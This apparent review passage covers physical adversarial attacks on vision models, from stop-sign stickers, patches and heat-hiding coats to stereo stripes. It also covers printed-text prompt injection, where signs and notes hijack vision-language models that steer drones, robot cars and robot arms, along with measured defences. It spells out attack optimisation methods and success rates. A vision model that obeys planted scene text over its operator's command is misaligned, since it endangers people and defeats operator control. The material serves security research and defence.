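A sensor's readings fluctuate slightly even when nothing in the scene changes. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) warns that a digital change can be too small for a camera to register. The change that fooled GoogLeNet on the panda image shifted each pixel value by about one of the 256 levels in an 8-bit image, and a camera could easily lose it.

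Blur averages away a fine pattern, while noise leaves the pattern in place and adds random errors to it. In a linear model most of those errors cancel, as they did in the example with 40,000 input values, so the attack still works. Noise is more likely to break an attack that depends on exact values or only just succeeds, which is consistent with the damage it did to the iterated methods.

The camera's software then fills in missing colours, removes noise and sharpens edges. A faint adversarial pattern can resemble the speckle that a noise filter is meant to remove. JPEG compression divides a picture into small blocks and stores the fine variation in each block less accurately than the broad shapes. Not every camera causes these losses. The one in Peri and Wool's car sent raw, uncompressed frames. Processing also differs between cameras, and Woo and Lee cite earlier work in which these differences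 strongly affected how reliably a patch worked.

### Everything around the object

A digital attacker can change every pixel in an image. Eykholt and colleagues point out that someone who alters a road sign cannot change the background, and cannot rely on it staying the same because it shifts as the camera moves. In a frame from Peri and Wool's camera, a sign 30 pixels wide covers at most 900 of 2.35 million pixels, or 0.04%.

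In a linear model, the combined effect of small changes is proportional to the number of pixels changed, so restricting the attacker to the sign divides that effect by about 2,600. The real loss is smaller, because pixels on the sign matter more to a sign detector than pixels in the sky. But the loss helps explain why physical attackers usually make strong changes in a small area. Wei, Tang and colleagues add that a change has to be strong for the sensor to pick it up.

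An attacker can sometimes alter part of an object's surroundings. Woo and Lee compared printed strips on the ground around a car with a patch on its roof. In digital tests the strips worked better, reducing the detector's confidence by 85.5%, compared with 72.6% for the roof patch. Outdoors in sunlight, the strips reduced confidence by only 57% and 25% in two tests, while the roof patches reduced it by 75% and 71%. Woo and Lee attribute the roof patch's better outdoor results to its more consistent visibility.

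The attacker also cannot adjust a patch to each view after putting it up. The patch's effect then depends on the camera's path, the distance and the visual surroundings (*AdvScene*, 2026).

### The 2017 dispute over moving cameras

Kurakin and colleagues photographed flat pages from roughly straight on, but a car's camera records a sign from many distances as the car approaches. Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (July 2017) that this movement defeats the attack. They printed altered stop signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 m and 1.5 m, where the prints look about as large as a full-size sign at 2 m and 5 m. For the iterated method against YOLO, a widely used object detector, the destruction rate was 32% at 0.5 m and 86% at 1.5 m.

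Lu and colleagues also attached larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it. YOLO mistook one altered print for a sports ball in two frames, but otherwise its results for altered and unaltered prints were similar. They concluded that a car could still recognise the sign by taking a majority vote over recent frames.

The evidence was weaker than the title suggests. YOLO found only 28% of the unaltered prints at 1.5 m, so the rates at that distance are based on few images. Lu and colleagues also acknowledged that their attack was inefficient because it also targeted parts of the detector's output unrelated to stop signs. Distance does not weaken every pattern, either. Coarser patterns, which they computed with the fast method for a separate sign classifier, had a destruction rate of 70% at 0.5 m but only 22% at 1.5 m, so a coarse pattern may work best from further away.

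OpenAI replied within a week with Athalye's (2017) *Robust adversarial inputs*, which confirmed that ordinary adversarial images are fragile. One such image made a classifier label a cat as a desktop computer, but enlarging it by a factor of 1.002 restored the correct label. In an image 300 pixels wide, that moves each edge by about a third of a pixel. Athalye also searched for an image that would fool the classifier at many sizes and angles, and found one. Athalye and colleagues then used this approach, optimising over transformations, to make a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labelled as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs from different viewpoints.

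Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign and filmed it from a moving car. Their classifier gave the wrong label they had chosen in 84.8% of the video frames. However, the frames had already been cropped to the sign. A car needs a detector to find the sign in the whole frame before identifying it.

In October 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues reported in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* that two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, found the altered signs in the videos about as well as real ones. They argued that cropping and resizing the sign for a classifier removes most of the effect of distance and angle, whereas a detector's own box rarely fits the sign exactly, so the pattern shifts inside it. This was a fair objection to drawing conclusions about cars from tests on a classifier. It did not show that detectors were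 safe, because nobody had designed those stickers to fool a detector, and Lu and colleagues did not claim that detectors were immune.

In December, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) produced a counterexample themselves in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*. They optimised patterns over frames from many videos and got Faster R-CNN to miss stop signs, though the patterns had to be large and obvious. Printing still made the patterns much less effective. With the first of three patterns pasted into video frames, the detector found the sign in one frame out of 110. With the same pattern printed and stuck on a real sign, it found the sign in 121 of 185 frames, a slightly higher share than for an ordinary, smaller sign nearby. Only the third and most extreme pattern worked reasonably well in print. The detector found the sign carrying it in 37% of frames, and the ordinary sign in 74%.

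Lu and colleagues found that small changes were easier to filter out than large ones. They halved the resolution of altered pictures and then enlarged them again. The detector then found the sign in all ten pictures where a small change, computed for that picture, had hidden it. With the first of the large patterns, it found the sign in only eight of 110 frames, up from one. The researchers suspect that small changes work by adding up many tiny numerical effects, which any disturbance upsets, while large ones contain shapes that the network recognises.

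*Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), by Eykholt's group, gave stronger evidence against the original claim. It reported that a printed poster over a stop sign fooled YOLO in 72.5% of outdoor video frames, and that stickers did so in 63.5%, so movement alone did not protect that detector. The poster was less reliable against a different model, Faster R-CNN, which it fooled in 85.9% of frames in the laboratory but only 40.2% outdoors.

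## Designing objects and patterns that survive the camera

The posters that fooled YOLO on video and the turtle that a classifier labelled a rifle both used patterns optimised for their average effect over many possible pictures. Athalye and colleagues, who made the turtle, call their version expectation over transformation, and many later physical attacks use it.

### One pattern, many views

The attacker picks a wrong label y* and looks for colours z that

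maximise the average over t of [log P(y* | t(z)) − λ · d(t(z), t(z₀))].

Each t is one random combination of angle, distance, lighting and noise, and t(z) is the picture the camera would then record. P is the probability the model assigns to y*, z₀ stands for the object's original colours, and d measures how different two pictures look to a person. A larger λ makes the change less visible.

The search is a loop:

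1. Draw a batch of random transformations.
2. Render the object under each one and run the model on the pictures.
3. Work out how a small change to each colour in the pattern would affect the objective in each picture, and average the results.
4. Change the pattern slightly in the direction that helps on average, keep the colours within the valid range, and go back to step 1.

Step 3 is easy when the picture is Mz + b, because M specifies which spots of the pattern contribute to which pixels. The fresh draws in step 1 keep the pattern from depending on a few particular views. Rendering takes time, so Athalye and colleagues drew as few as eight new poses for each batch of 40 and reused the rest.

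A sticker with two spots shows what the averaging does. The attacker can brighten or darken each spot by up to 10 steps, written z₁ and z₂. From nearby, the camera records the spots separately, and the detector's score for a stop sign is

s = 0.8 − 0.10z₁ + 0.01z₂.

From far away the spots blend into one pixel, and the score is

s = 0.8 − 0.09 × (z₁ + z₂)/2.

The detector reports a sign if the score is above zero. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the detector assigns to a stop sign, so the attacker wants a high loss.

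| Sticker | Score, near | Score, far | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.37 |
| Spot 1 brighter, spot 2 darker | −0.3 | 0.8 | 0.61 |
| Both spots brighter | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.74 |

An attacker who considers only the near view darkens spot 2, which lowers the near score by an extra 0.1. From far away, the bright and dark spots cancel and the sticker has no effect. An attacker who averages over both views brightens spot 2 instead, which adds 0.1 to the near score but lowers the far score by 0.45. This sticker is weaker up close, but the detector misses the sign at both distances.

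A high average does not guarantee success in every view, since the search may raise the average by improving results at several easy angles at the expense of a difficult one. Athalye and colleagues also point out that their method has no guarantee for views outside the range the attacker sampled.

### Shape, colour and smoothness

A road sign attacker cannot repaint the sky, so the calculation has to confine the pattern to the object. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, write the altered picture as

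x′ = (1 − M) · x + M · p,

where p is the pattern and M is now a mask, a grid with ones where the pattern goes and zeros elsewhere. Eykholt and colleagues also used the mask to choose a good place for their stickers. They first let the change cover the whole sign, with a penalty that favoured changing only a few pixels, and saw where the changes gathered. They then put a mask shaped like graffiti over those areas and repeated the calculation.

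Two further terms deal with losses in printing and in the camera. The non-printability score penalises colours that the printer cannot make. According to *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023), it came from the group that made adversarial eyeglass frames in 2016. For each colour in the pattern, the attacker multiplies its distances from all the printable colours together, then adds up the results. Suppose a printer can make only two greys, with brightness 0.2 and 0.6. A grey of 0.6 scores 0.4 × 0 = 0 because the printer can match it exactly, while a grey of 0.9 scores 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.

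The smoothness term, called total variation, adds up the differences in brightness between neighbouring spots. A row with brightness 0, 10, 0, 10 has a total variation of 30, while 0, 0, 10, 10 has only 10. If the camera blends each pair of spots into one pixel, the rough row becomes 5, 5 and loses its pattern, while the smooth row becomes 0, 10 and keeps its contrast.

With both terms, the attacker's problem is to

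minimise (average loss for y*) + κ₁ × (total variation) + κ₂ × (non-printability score),

where κ₁ and κ₂ set how much each term counts.

A list of printable colours helps only if the printer makes the same errors every time. Athalye and colleagues found that colours varied from one 3D print to the next, so instead of using such a list, they added random colour errors to the transformations.

### Eyeglass frames, 2016

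Sharif, Bhagavatula, Bauer and Reiter attacked face recognition with printed eyeglass frames in *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016). They started with frames in one solid colour and used the model's gradient to adjust the colours over a set of photographs of the wearer, so that the attack would still work when the wearer's head moved slightly. *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* (2020) describes how they printed the front of the frames on an ordinary inkjet printer and stuck it to real glasses. The frames covered about 6.5% of the face image.

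The wearer of the frames avoided recognition more than 80% of the time, according to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017). The frames could also make the system mistake the wearer for a specific other person, but the success rate depended on which person.

The design accounted for colour errors in printing and for slight movement, but Eykholt and colleagues note that the tests involved little variation in distance, pose or lighting. Each pair of frames also worked only for the face it was made for.

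Sharif's group later judged the eyeglass frames too conspicuous and trained a neural network on pictures of real glasses to generate more ordinary designs. *Attacking Face Recognition with T-shirts* (2022) reports that the least successful attempt to avoid recognition with such glasses still caused the system to misidentify the wearer in 81% of video frames, though the experiments were small.

### Road-sign stickers, 2017

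Eykholt and colleagues wanted an attack that worked at the distances and angles the eyeglass tests had left out. They trained two sign classifiers and tried to make each classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign. In stationary tests, they photographed the sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees to the side.

A poster that covered the whole sign with a subtle pattern produced the chosen wrong label from all 15 positions, and so did a set of black and white blocks. Stickers that spelled out words like graffiti succeeded from only 10 of them. Against the second classifier, similar blocks worked from 12 positions and in 87.5% of the frames filmed from a car that started about 250 feet from the sign and drove at up to 20 mph.

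These results depend partly on how carefully the researchers cropped the pictures. When they cropped at random, keeping most of the sign in view, the blocks' success rate fell from 100% to 70% against the first classifier and from 80% to 60% against the second. The first classifier still gave some wrong label 90% of the time, and the second always did.

The two groups disagreed about where the sampled views should come from. Eykholt and colleagues combined real photographs of signs with computed changes because they thought computed changes alone could miss subtle physical effects. Athalye and colleagues objected that taking and preparing many photographs of every object takes a lot of work and is sometimes impossible, and that the approach does not obviously extend to three-dimensional objects. Each method worked in its own group's tests, but nobody compared the two on the same object.

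### 3D-printed objects, 2017

A camera may see a solid object from the front, back or sides, so its pattern has to work from viewpoints that share little or no visible surface. Athalye and colleagues rendered each object at random rotations, distances and light levels, and added camera noise and colour errors for the versions they meant to print.

"Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" reports a simulated test of 200 combinations of an object and a randomly chosen wrong label. The model gave the chosen label in 83.4% of views on average, although some combinations did much worse. The researchers then printed a turtle and a baseball and photographed each 100 times from different viewpoints. The model gave the chosen label more often for the turtle. It labelled the baseball as an espresso, the chosen label, in 59 photographs, as something else in 31 and correctly in 10.

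When the model did not label the turtle a rifle, it often labelled it a revolver or a holster. This suggests that the pattern pushed the model towards a group of related labels, which would help the pattern keep working when the picture changed slightly.

### The adversarial patch, 2017

The frames, stickers and turtle were each designed for one face, sign or shape. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) designed a sticker that an attacker could put next to almost anything. They averaged the objective over many unrelated photographs, as well as over the patch's position, size and rotation, so the pattern could not depend on any particular background.

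In their demonstration, a classifier labeled a photo of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. With the printed patch beside the banana, it labeled the photo "toaster" with 99% confidence. Brown and colleagues explain that a photo may show several objects, but the classifier must choose one label, and the patch gives it stronger evidence than any real object in the picture.

Consistent with this explanation, Brown and colleagues expected an object detector, which labels each object separately, to report a toaster and still find the banana. An attacker who wants to hide an object from a detector therefore needs a different goal, such as lowering the score of every box the detector draws around the object.

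### What robustness costs

A pattern that has to work from more views usually needs a bigger change. Athalye and colleagues made flat images that withstood rotations of up to 22.5 degrees and moderate changes in size, and solid objects that worked from any side. On their measure of colour difference, the change to the solid objects was about 100 times as large as the change to the flat images.

Eykholt and colleagues found the same trade-off with a right-turn sign. To keep the pattern subtle, they limited it to the arrow and penalized its size more heavily. The classifier labeled the sign a stop sign, as they intended, from 11 of 15 positions, whereas their poster on the stop sign had worked from all 15.

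Patches mainly need more area to survive the camera. Brown and colleagues cite an attack that fooled a model on most of a set of tiny images by changing a single pixel, 0.1% of each picture. The attacker knew the model, could choose a different pixel for each image and accepted any wrong answer. A patch must be much larger if it has to produce one chosen answer anywhere in any picture, on a model the attacker doesn't know.

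Attackers can make a large pattern look innocent instead of making it small. Brown and colleagues made one patch resemble a tie-dyed peace sign, and it kept much of its effect. The survey *Face De-Identification* (2026) describes attacks on face recognition that use ordinary decorative stickers. People may notice such objects without guessing their purpose, and perhaps no one is looking at the camera's images.

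### Designing against an unknown model

Eykholt and colleagues had the weights of the models they attacked. An attacker without the weights has to rely on surrogate models. A pattern that fits one surrogate may exploit a quirk of that model, just as a pattern that fits one view may depend on that view. As with views, the attacker optimizes over several surrogates at once, adding up their losses and looking for a pattern that works on all of them.

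Brown and colleagues optimised a patch on four classifiers and tested it on a fifth, using image files. It worked much better than a real picture of a toaster. When they printed a patch and tried it on an image recognition app for phones, it had some effect only if it filled a large part of the picture. They had not limited the patch to printable colours, which may partly explain why it worked less well in print.

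Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*, measured transfer with real clothing. They designed one coat to hide its wearer using one detector, YOLOv9, as a surrogate, and another using YOLOv9 and two other detectors. They then tested both coats on nine detectors not used in either design, including DINO and YOLOv8. Against DINO, the success rate was 19% for the single-detector coat and 57% for the three-detector coat. Against YOLOv8, the rates were 50% and 68%.

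The gain is large, but the tests were fairly easy for the attacker because each of the nine detectors belongs to the same broad family as one of the three surrogates. A company's own model might have less in common with the surrogates.

### Patterns learned through a real camera

Expectation over transformation depends on a simulated camera, which never exactly matches a real one. Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, measured the resulting loss of effectiveness. Without a patch, two detectors' average confidence in the correct object was 97%. Patches added to the image files lowered it to 66%, but the same patches lowered it only to 90% when printed on an industrial machine that cost about $35,000.

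The PAPLA system replaces the simulation with a projector and a camera. The projector casts a patch onto the object, the camera takes a picture, and the software uses the detector's response to adjust the patch before the next projection. The picture already includes the effects of colour errors, surface texture and room lighting, so the attacker doesn't have to model them.

In the laboratory, YOLOv3 still detected a stop sign with 100% confidence and a model car with 96% confidence when a printed patch was used. The patch learned by projection reduced these figures to zero and 16%. Outdoors, a different detector's confidence fell from 95% to zero for a real parked car and from 95% to 39% for a stop sign. A system with a low threshold would still count 39% as a detection.

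The patch had more effect at longer distances. The detector's confidence in the model car typically fell by under 1% at half a metre, 16% at one metre and 77% at one and a half metres. Beyond that, the detector did not find the car even without a patch. The attack therefore worked best where the detector was already close to failing, which makes the method look more effective than it is.

The patch may also suit the attacker's camera better than the victim's. Biton and colleagues repeated the YOLOv3 test using a camera with two side-by-side lenses and counted the higher of the two confidence scores. The score for the model car rose from 16% to 59%. A camera on a passing car would view the scene from much further to one side, and its position would keep changing.

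PAPLA also needs a clear line of sight, a solid and preferably pale surface, and an object that stays still. It reduced the detector's confidence by 100% on white, light grey and yellow cups, but by only about 45% on blue ones. The projected light is also more noticeable than a sticker. Learning the patch through a real camera did not make it work reliably on unknown models. A patch that hid the stop sign completely from YOLOv3 had no effect on three of the four other detectors.

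### Clothing for thermal cameras

A thermal camera records the heat that a surface gives off, so ink is of little use. Zhu and colleagues put squares of insulating material inside a coat. The squares block body heat and look black to the camera, but the coat looks normal in ordinary light. The attacker can choose only the position and orientation of each square, not its colour.

To prepare for every viewing angle, they built 3D models of a person and a coat and covered them with real thermal photographs taken day and night, indoors and outdoors. The software rendered the wearer from all sides, shifted the squares slightly, varied their brightness and changed the background. It then moved the squares to lower the detector's score for the person.

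They tested the real coat on volunteers who turned around on the spot 3, 5 or 7 metres from a thermal camera.

| Clothing | Missed by YOLOv9, indoors | Missed by YOLOv9, outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coat | 7.1% | 8.4% |
| Squares in random places | 26.5% | 23.0% |
| Squares in optimised places | 80.1% | 76.9% |

Any insulation makes a person look less like a person to a thermal camera, so the comparison with random squares is needed to measure the effect of placement. Placement accounts for more than 50 percentage points of the success rate. The optimised coat had a success rate of 86.4% in simulation, and the real coat's rate was only about six to ten points lower.

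The 3D model handles viewing angle well, with a success rate above 77% from every side at 5 metres. It helps less with resolution, and the effect dropped quickly beyond 8 metres. A car at 30 km/h covers 8 metres in about a second, so its detector might well have found the wearer before the coat began to work.

The coat also depends on its squares being cooler than the body. Above about 30°C they are nearly as warm, and the pattern fades. Crossed arms, which cover part of the pattern, reduced the success rate for a standing wearer from 81% to 61%. Zhu and colleagues counted a person as missed whenever the detector's confidence was below 70%, so a system with a lower threshold would miss fewer people.

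### Stripes and stereo depth

Some systems use two cameras side by side to judge distance. Software looks for the same point in both pictures and measures how far it has shifted between them. The distance is

focal length in pixels × gap between the cameras ÷ shift in pixels.

With a focal length of 2,000 pixels and cameras 12 cm apart, a point 10 metres away shifts by 2,000 × 0.12 ÷ 10 = 24 pixels between the two images. If the point lies on a surface with stripes that repeat every 6 pixels, the stripes match just as well at shifts of 18 or 30 pixels. A match at 30 pixels would place the surface 8 metres away, and a match at 18 pixels would place it 13.3 metres away.

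The error persists as the cameras approach. At 5 metres, the correct shift is 48 pixels and the stripes repeat every 12, so the nearer false match, at 60 pixels, gives a distance of 4 metres, again 20% too close. Exact colours matter little, and the attacker needs no gradient from the model. The stripes only have to stay wide enough for the cameras to resolve and distinct enough to match.

Researchers led by Sara Rampazzi found this weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models, according to the University of Florida's September announcement, *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026). They projected a pattern like a checkerboard onto the back of a vehicle, and an autonomous vehicle's perception system underestimated the distance to part of it by enough to trigger a response such as braking. A small pattern can be enough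 if it is in the right place. The announcement gives no success rates, so it doesn't establish how reliable the effect is.

Earlier attacks on stereo depth often calculated a detailed pattern from the model. In *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation*, Liu, Kuang and colleagues (2025) criticise such attacks for unrealistic assumptions, such as that the attacker can alter the left and right pictures separately. A digital attacker can do that, but a physical object presents the same surface to both cameras. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) therefore renders one camouflage pattern as each camera would see it, to blend an object into the background.

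Xing, Cao and colleagues (2025) found in *DepthVanish* that repeated, optimised textures misled depth software in image files but worked poorly as physical patches. Leaving regular gaps between the textures made the patches much more effective, including against a commercial depth camera. Plain stripes work because they have the same kind of broad, regular structure.

Stripes only affect systems that match two views, as stereo cameras do, and a defender can look for them. Rampazzi's team changed conventional matching software to recognise repeated patterns and avoid the false match, and modified the AI models to respond differently to these patterns. The fix would also be useful without an attack, because an ordinary fence can cause the same error.

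## Printed words that vision-language models take as instructions

Printed letters, like the stripes that mislead stereo cameras, are broad, high-contrast shapes, and they lose little detail when printed and then captured by a camera. They became useful to attackers when developers began to put vision-language models into robots. These models take a picture and a written question or command, and reply in text that the robot's software can carry out. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, also describe vision-language-action models, which take the same two inputs and output the robot's actions. Both kinds of model process the picture and the operator's command together, so an attacker who puts up a sign can add words to the model's input without access to the command.

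### Why writing survives the camera

With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, as in the earlier examples, a letter 20 cm tall spans 2,000 × 0.2 ÷ 25 = 16 pixels at 25 metres. That is enough to read it, while a fine printed pattern would have blended into grey. Colour errors also matter less, because a slightly grey "A" is still readable. The attacker doesn't have to average over thousands of simulated views, as the designers of the turtle did, because the model has already learned to read writing in many fonts, sizes and kinds of light.

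In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) printed instructions on objects such as paper bags and placed them in front of a small ground vehicle that a vision-language model was steering. With GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the attack succeeded in 93% of trials at 1 metre, 82% at 3 metres and 36% at 5 metres. Darkness made little difference, but blur from driving over rough grass reduced the rate to 30%. Ling and colleagues call the attack highly robust to viewing angle, but this is hard to reconcile with their own success rates of 69% at 45 degrees and 12% at 60 degrees. At 60 degrees the attack usually failed even though volunteers still rated the text as moderately readable.

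Printed instructions also have to fill enough of the picture to work. In a simulated city, the attack on GPT-4o worked 84% of the time when the bag filled 5% of the picture, but only 8% of the time when it filled 3%. In a 1,936 × 1,216 pixel frame from the 2,000-pixel camera, a board 0.75 m wide must be within about 4 metres to fill 5%. A short instruction in large letters would be readable from further away than a full sentence on the same board.

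### Labels and instructions

A printed instruction changes what the model does even if the model has identified every object correctly, unlike a misleading label, which makes the model misidentify an object.

The earliest of these attacks used labels. *Not What You Asked For* (Iranmanesh and Liu, 2026) traces them to a 2021 demonstration on CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. When researchers stuck a handwritten label on an object, CLIP classified the object as whatever the label named. In SCAM, a later benchmark of 99 models, handwritten labels reduced accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points.

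Iranmanesh and Liu put stickers bearing the target object's name around simulated homes and sent a robot to fetch the real object. The attack succeeded in 67.8% of the 59 episodes where they could separate its effect from the robot's ordinary failures. The robot often picked up and delivered the wrong object. It stored the false label in its map of the room, so the error persisted after the sticker left its view. However, the robot's original detector does not match pictures with text as CLIP does, so the researchers had to add CLIP to make the robot vulnerable. The result applies to robots that rely on CLIP or something similar.

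### CHAI: choosing the words and the colours

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI* (short for "command hijacking against embodied AI"), attacked three systems. The first was a drone that had to choose between two roofs for an emergency landing. The second was DriveLM, which picks a driving action after a model answers a series of questions about street pictures. The third was CloudTrack, drone software that searches for a car matching a description.

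The signs cover both kinds of attack. "POLICE SANTA CRUZ" on a civilian car is a label, and "Proceed onward" is an instruction. "Safe to land" is in between, since it describes the roof but also supplies the judgment that the drone has to make.

The design has two stages. In the first, a language model proposes short phrases, the researchers test each one on a set of pictures, and the results guide the next proposal, which produces a short list of promising phrases. In the second, a search program tries combinations of phrase and colour, keeps the ones that succeed most often and samples more like them. The attacker needs access to the target model's answers but not its weights.

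The wording of a sign mattered more than its appearance. In the landing task with GPT-4o, signs with poorly chosen words in optimised colours succeeded 6% of the time, while signs with good words in plain colours succeeded 26% of the time. Optimising both raised the rate to 73%. It is unclear why colour matters so much when the model can already read the sign.

The table gives success rates on pictures the researchers did not use to design the signs. The second model is InternVL2.5 8B, a small model with public weights.

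| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing, simulator pictures | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Driving, edited street photographs | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Car tracking, simulator pictures | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Robot car, printed sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robot car, printed sign beside the route | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

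InternVL often gave the attacker's answer even without a sign, so the columns without a sign matter when reading its results. In the driving test, the sign made that answer only 18 percentage points more frequent.

Press reports give slightly different rates from the paper. The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* gives 68.1% for landing, 81.8% for driving and 95.5% for tracking. The paper's results table gives 72.8% for landing, 81.8% for driving and 92.0% for tracking, for GPT-4o on the pictures used to design the signs. The 95.5% appears in the paper's introduction as a maximum, and the 68.1% may come from an earlier version. All three rates come from pictures with the sign added by software. In a separate flight simulation, the drone always chose the safe roof when there was no sign, but chose the dangerous one in 92% of runs with the sign.

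Only the last two rows of the table involve paper and a real camera. The researchers put one small robot car in front of another, so that the right command for the rear car was to stop, and printed a sign telling it to go on. They counted an attack as successful when the model gave the attacker's command. GPT-4o's explanations mentioned the risk of a collision and then cited the sign as a reason to proceed.

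Printing caused much smaller losses than Kurakin and colleagues measured for faint pixel patterns. The table can't show exactly how much effectiveness the sign lost in print, because the robot car's task was different from the one with street photographs. For comparison, Burbano and colleagues also tried a pixel-optimised patch in the landing task, and it succeeded only 10% of the time, although against a different model.

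### Newer models, lower averages

In *Devil in the Lens*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o, now several generations old, and 11 other models on more than 200 photographs taken with Meta smart glasses. They used printed signs to try to make a model refuse a task, point the wearer to the wrong exit, deny that there were stairs ahead, or describe people and events unfairly.

At 1 metre, the success rate ranged from 67% for Qwen3-VL-235B, a large Chinese model, to 7% for a much smaller model from the same family. Gemini 3 Flash followed the signs in 41% of cases and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 12%. At 2.5 metres, the rate fell to 29% for the large Qwen model and from 26% to zero for GPT-4o. Larger models were generally more vulnerable, perhaps because they read small print better. But newer models could be safer on particular questions: in clear close-up photographs, the signs about stairs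 misled Gemini 2.5 Flash 88% of the time and never misled Gemini 3 Flash.

GPT-4o did far worse in the trials by Ling and colleagues, partly because of how they counted successful attacks. They addressed the model by the name its operator had given it, and counted any reply containing the attacker's chosen word as a success. In the exit test, Li and colleagues counted a wrong direction as a success only if the model did not attribute it to the sign.

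Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, tested 20 unoptimised notes on models planning for a robot arm that sorts fruit and vegetables into baskets. The notes succeeded in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B. Success varied widely between notes. Those written to look like orders from an operator, the system or a safety procedure worked in 57% to 80% of trials with GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on the command. Vague labels such as "Final collection point" never worked on any model. This is consistent with the CLIP results, because these labels did not misname an object and the operator's command had already specified where the fruit should go.

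When the operator gave a more detailed command that spelled out the whole sorting rule, notes that proposed a different rule began to work. Their success rate with Gemini rose from 0% to 38%. In 99.9% of successful attacks, the model's stated reasoning mentioned the note. The models had usually read the operator's command correctly but followed the note instead.

The study has 5,670 trials but only 63 different photographs, and each combination of photograph, command and model accounts for ten near-identical trials. The models wrote plans, but the arm did not carry them out.

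### Robots that turn pictures directly into movement

Vision-language-action models have so far been harder to hijack with a sign. *LIBERO-VIFO* (Qian, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of them with 1,347 visual cues, including text, arrows, signs and hand gestures, in 40 simulated tasks. When the cue and the operator's instruction called for different tasks, no model completed the cue's task. On a real robot arm, the one model tested kept stacking cups as instructed, even though a note reading "STOP" was in view.

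This may reflect limited ability more than safety, since the models completed the cue's task in at most 61% of attempts even when the operator told them to follow the cue. Conflicting cues also did some harm without taking control, reducing one model's success at its proper task from 97% to 84%.

With no instruction, the models completed the cue's task in 32% to 60% of attempts, which suggests that an idle robot might act on a sign. But one of the highest rates, 59.8%, came from OpenVLA-OFT, a model that never completed the task when told to follow the cue. It probably recognised the scene from training and did what it usually did there. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that such shortcuts may explain some of their results. They drew most cues directly onto the camera image. When they instead placed text, signs and codes as objects in the simulated room, completion without an instruction fell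 by 35 percentage points on average.

### Which writing should a robot obey?

The simplest defence is to remove all writing from the picture before the model receives it. In the fruit-sorting test, this stopped every attack. Telling the model to ignore written instructions in the scene reduced the attack success rate to 0.3% for Gemini but only to 6.7% for GPT-4o. Asking the model a second time whether its plan matched the command reduced the rate to 2.9% and 4.1%, respectively.

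Robots need to read text to do their work. A warehouse robot has to find the right shelf, and a robot handling medicine has to read the packet. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) describes two errors by a robot arm running on GPT-4o. The arm picked up a freshly painted toy despite a handwritten warning that the paint was wet, and it refused a harmless request because a nearby artwork contained the words "stop look around". A rule to ignore all text would have prevented the refusal, but it would also make the robot ignore warnings like the one about wet paint.

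Li and colleagues therefore blur only text that a second language model rates as suspicious. With this defense, signs misled the large Qwen model between 12% and 15% of the time on the three tasks where they had previously misled it every time. Ling and colleagues found that selective filters generally let more attacks through than filters that remove all text, because a harmful instruction need not contain suspicious words.

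Authenticating the source of a command is no easier. Burbano and colleagues point out that a car has to respond to signs held up by road workers it has not encountered before, whereas a household device could accept commands only from people it recognizes.

### What still limits the attacker

The sign has to be in view and large enough to read when the model makes its decision. Knowing the target also helps. Burbano and colleagues assumed the attacker knew the drone's or car's standing instructions and could practise on the same model. A sign designed for one picture of the roofs succeeded 84% of the time, but only 48% of the time on new pictures. An attacker who cannot predict the view therefore does better with a more general sign.

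People can also read the sign, and may take it down. Writing it in a foreign language hides the meaning from some of them, and Burbano and colleagues got DriveLM to turn left with signs in Chinese and Spanish. In tests by Ling and colleagues, switching from English to Chinese, French or Spanish barely affected the attack's success against GPT-4o but reduced it from 98% to about 20% against GPT-4 Turbo. Li and colleagues also tried ink that shows only under ultraviolet light, so the attacker has to light the sign as well.

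The main limit on attacks against cars may be that these models do not yet do the driving. Ismail (2026), in *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*, quotes a source at a self-driving company who said that no production car's behaviour depended solely on a vision-language model. Mobileye, which sells driving systems, told Ismail that the attack would matter only for a car that relied on such a model alone, and that its own system checks the result with other models and safety rules. Smart glasses have fewer checks because the model's answer goes straight to the wearer, and a blind person who asks whether there are stairs ahead may have no easy way to check the answer. Li and colleagues sent their photographs to the models separately, so their rates do not measure Meta's own assistant.

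## Light, sound and radio interference aimed at cameras

Unlike a printed sign, an attack that uses light, sound or radio waves to change how a camera records the scene stops when the attacker switches off the equipment. These signals give the attacker less control than ink does, because none of them can produce such a detailed pattern.

### Saturation

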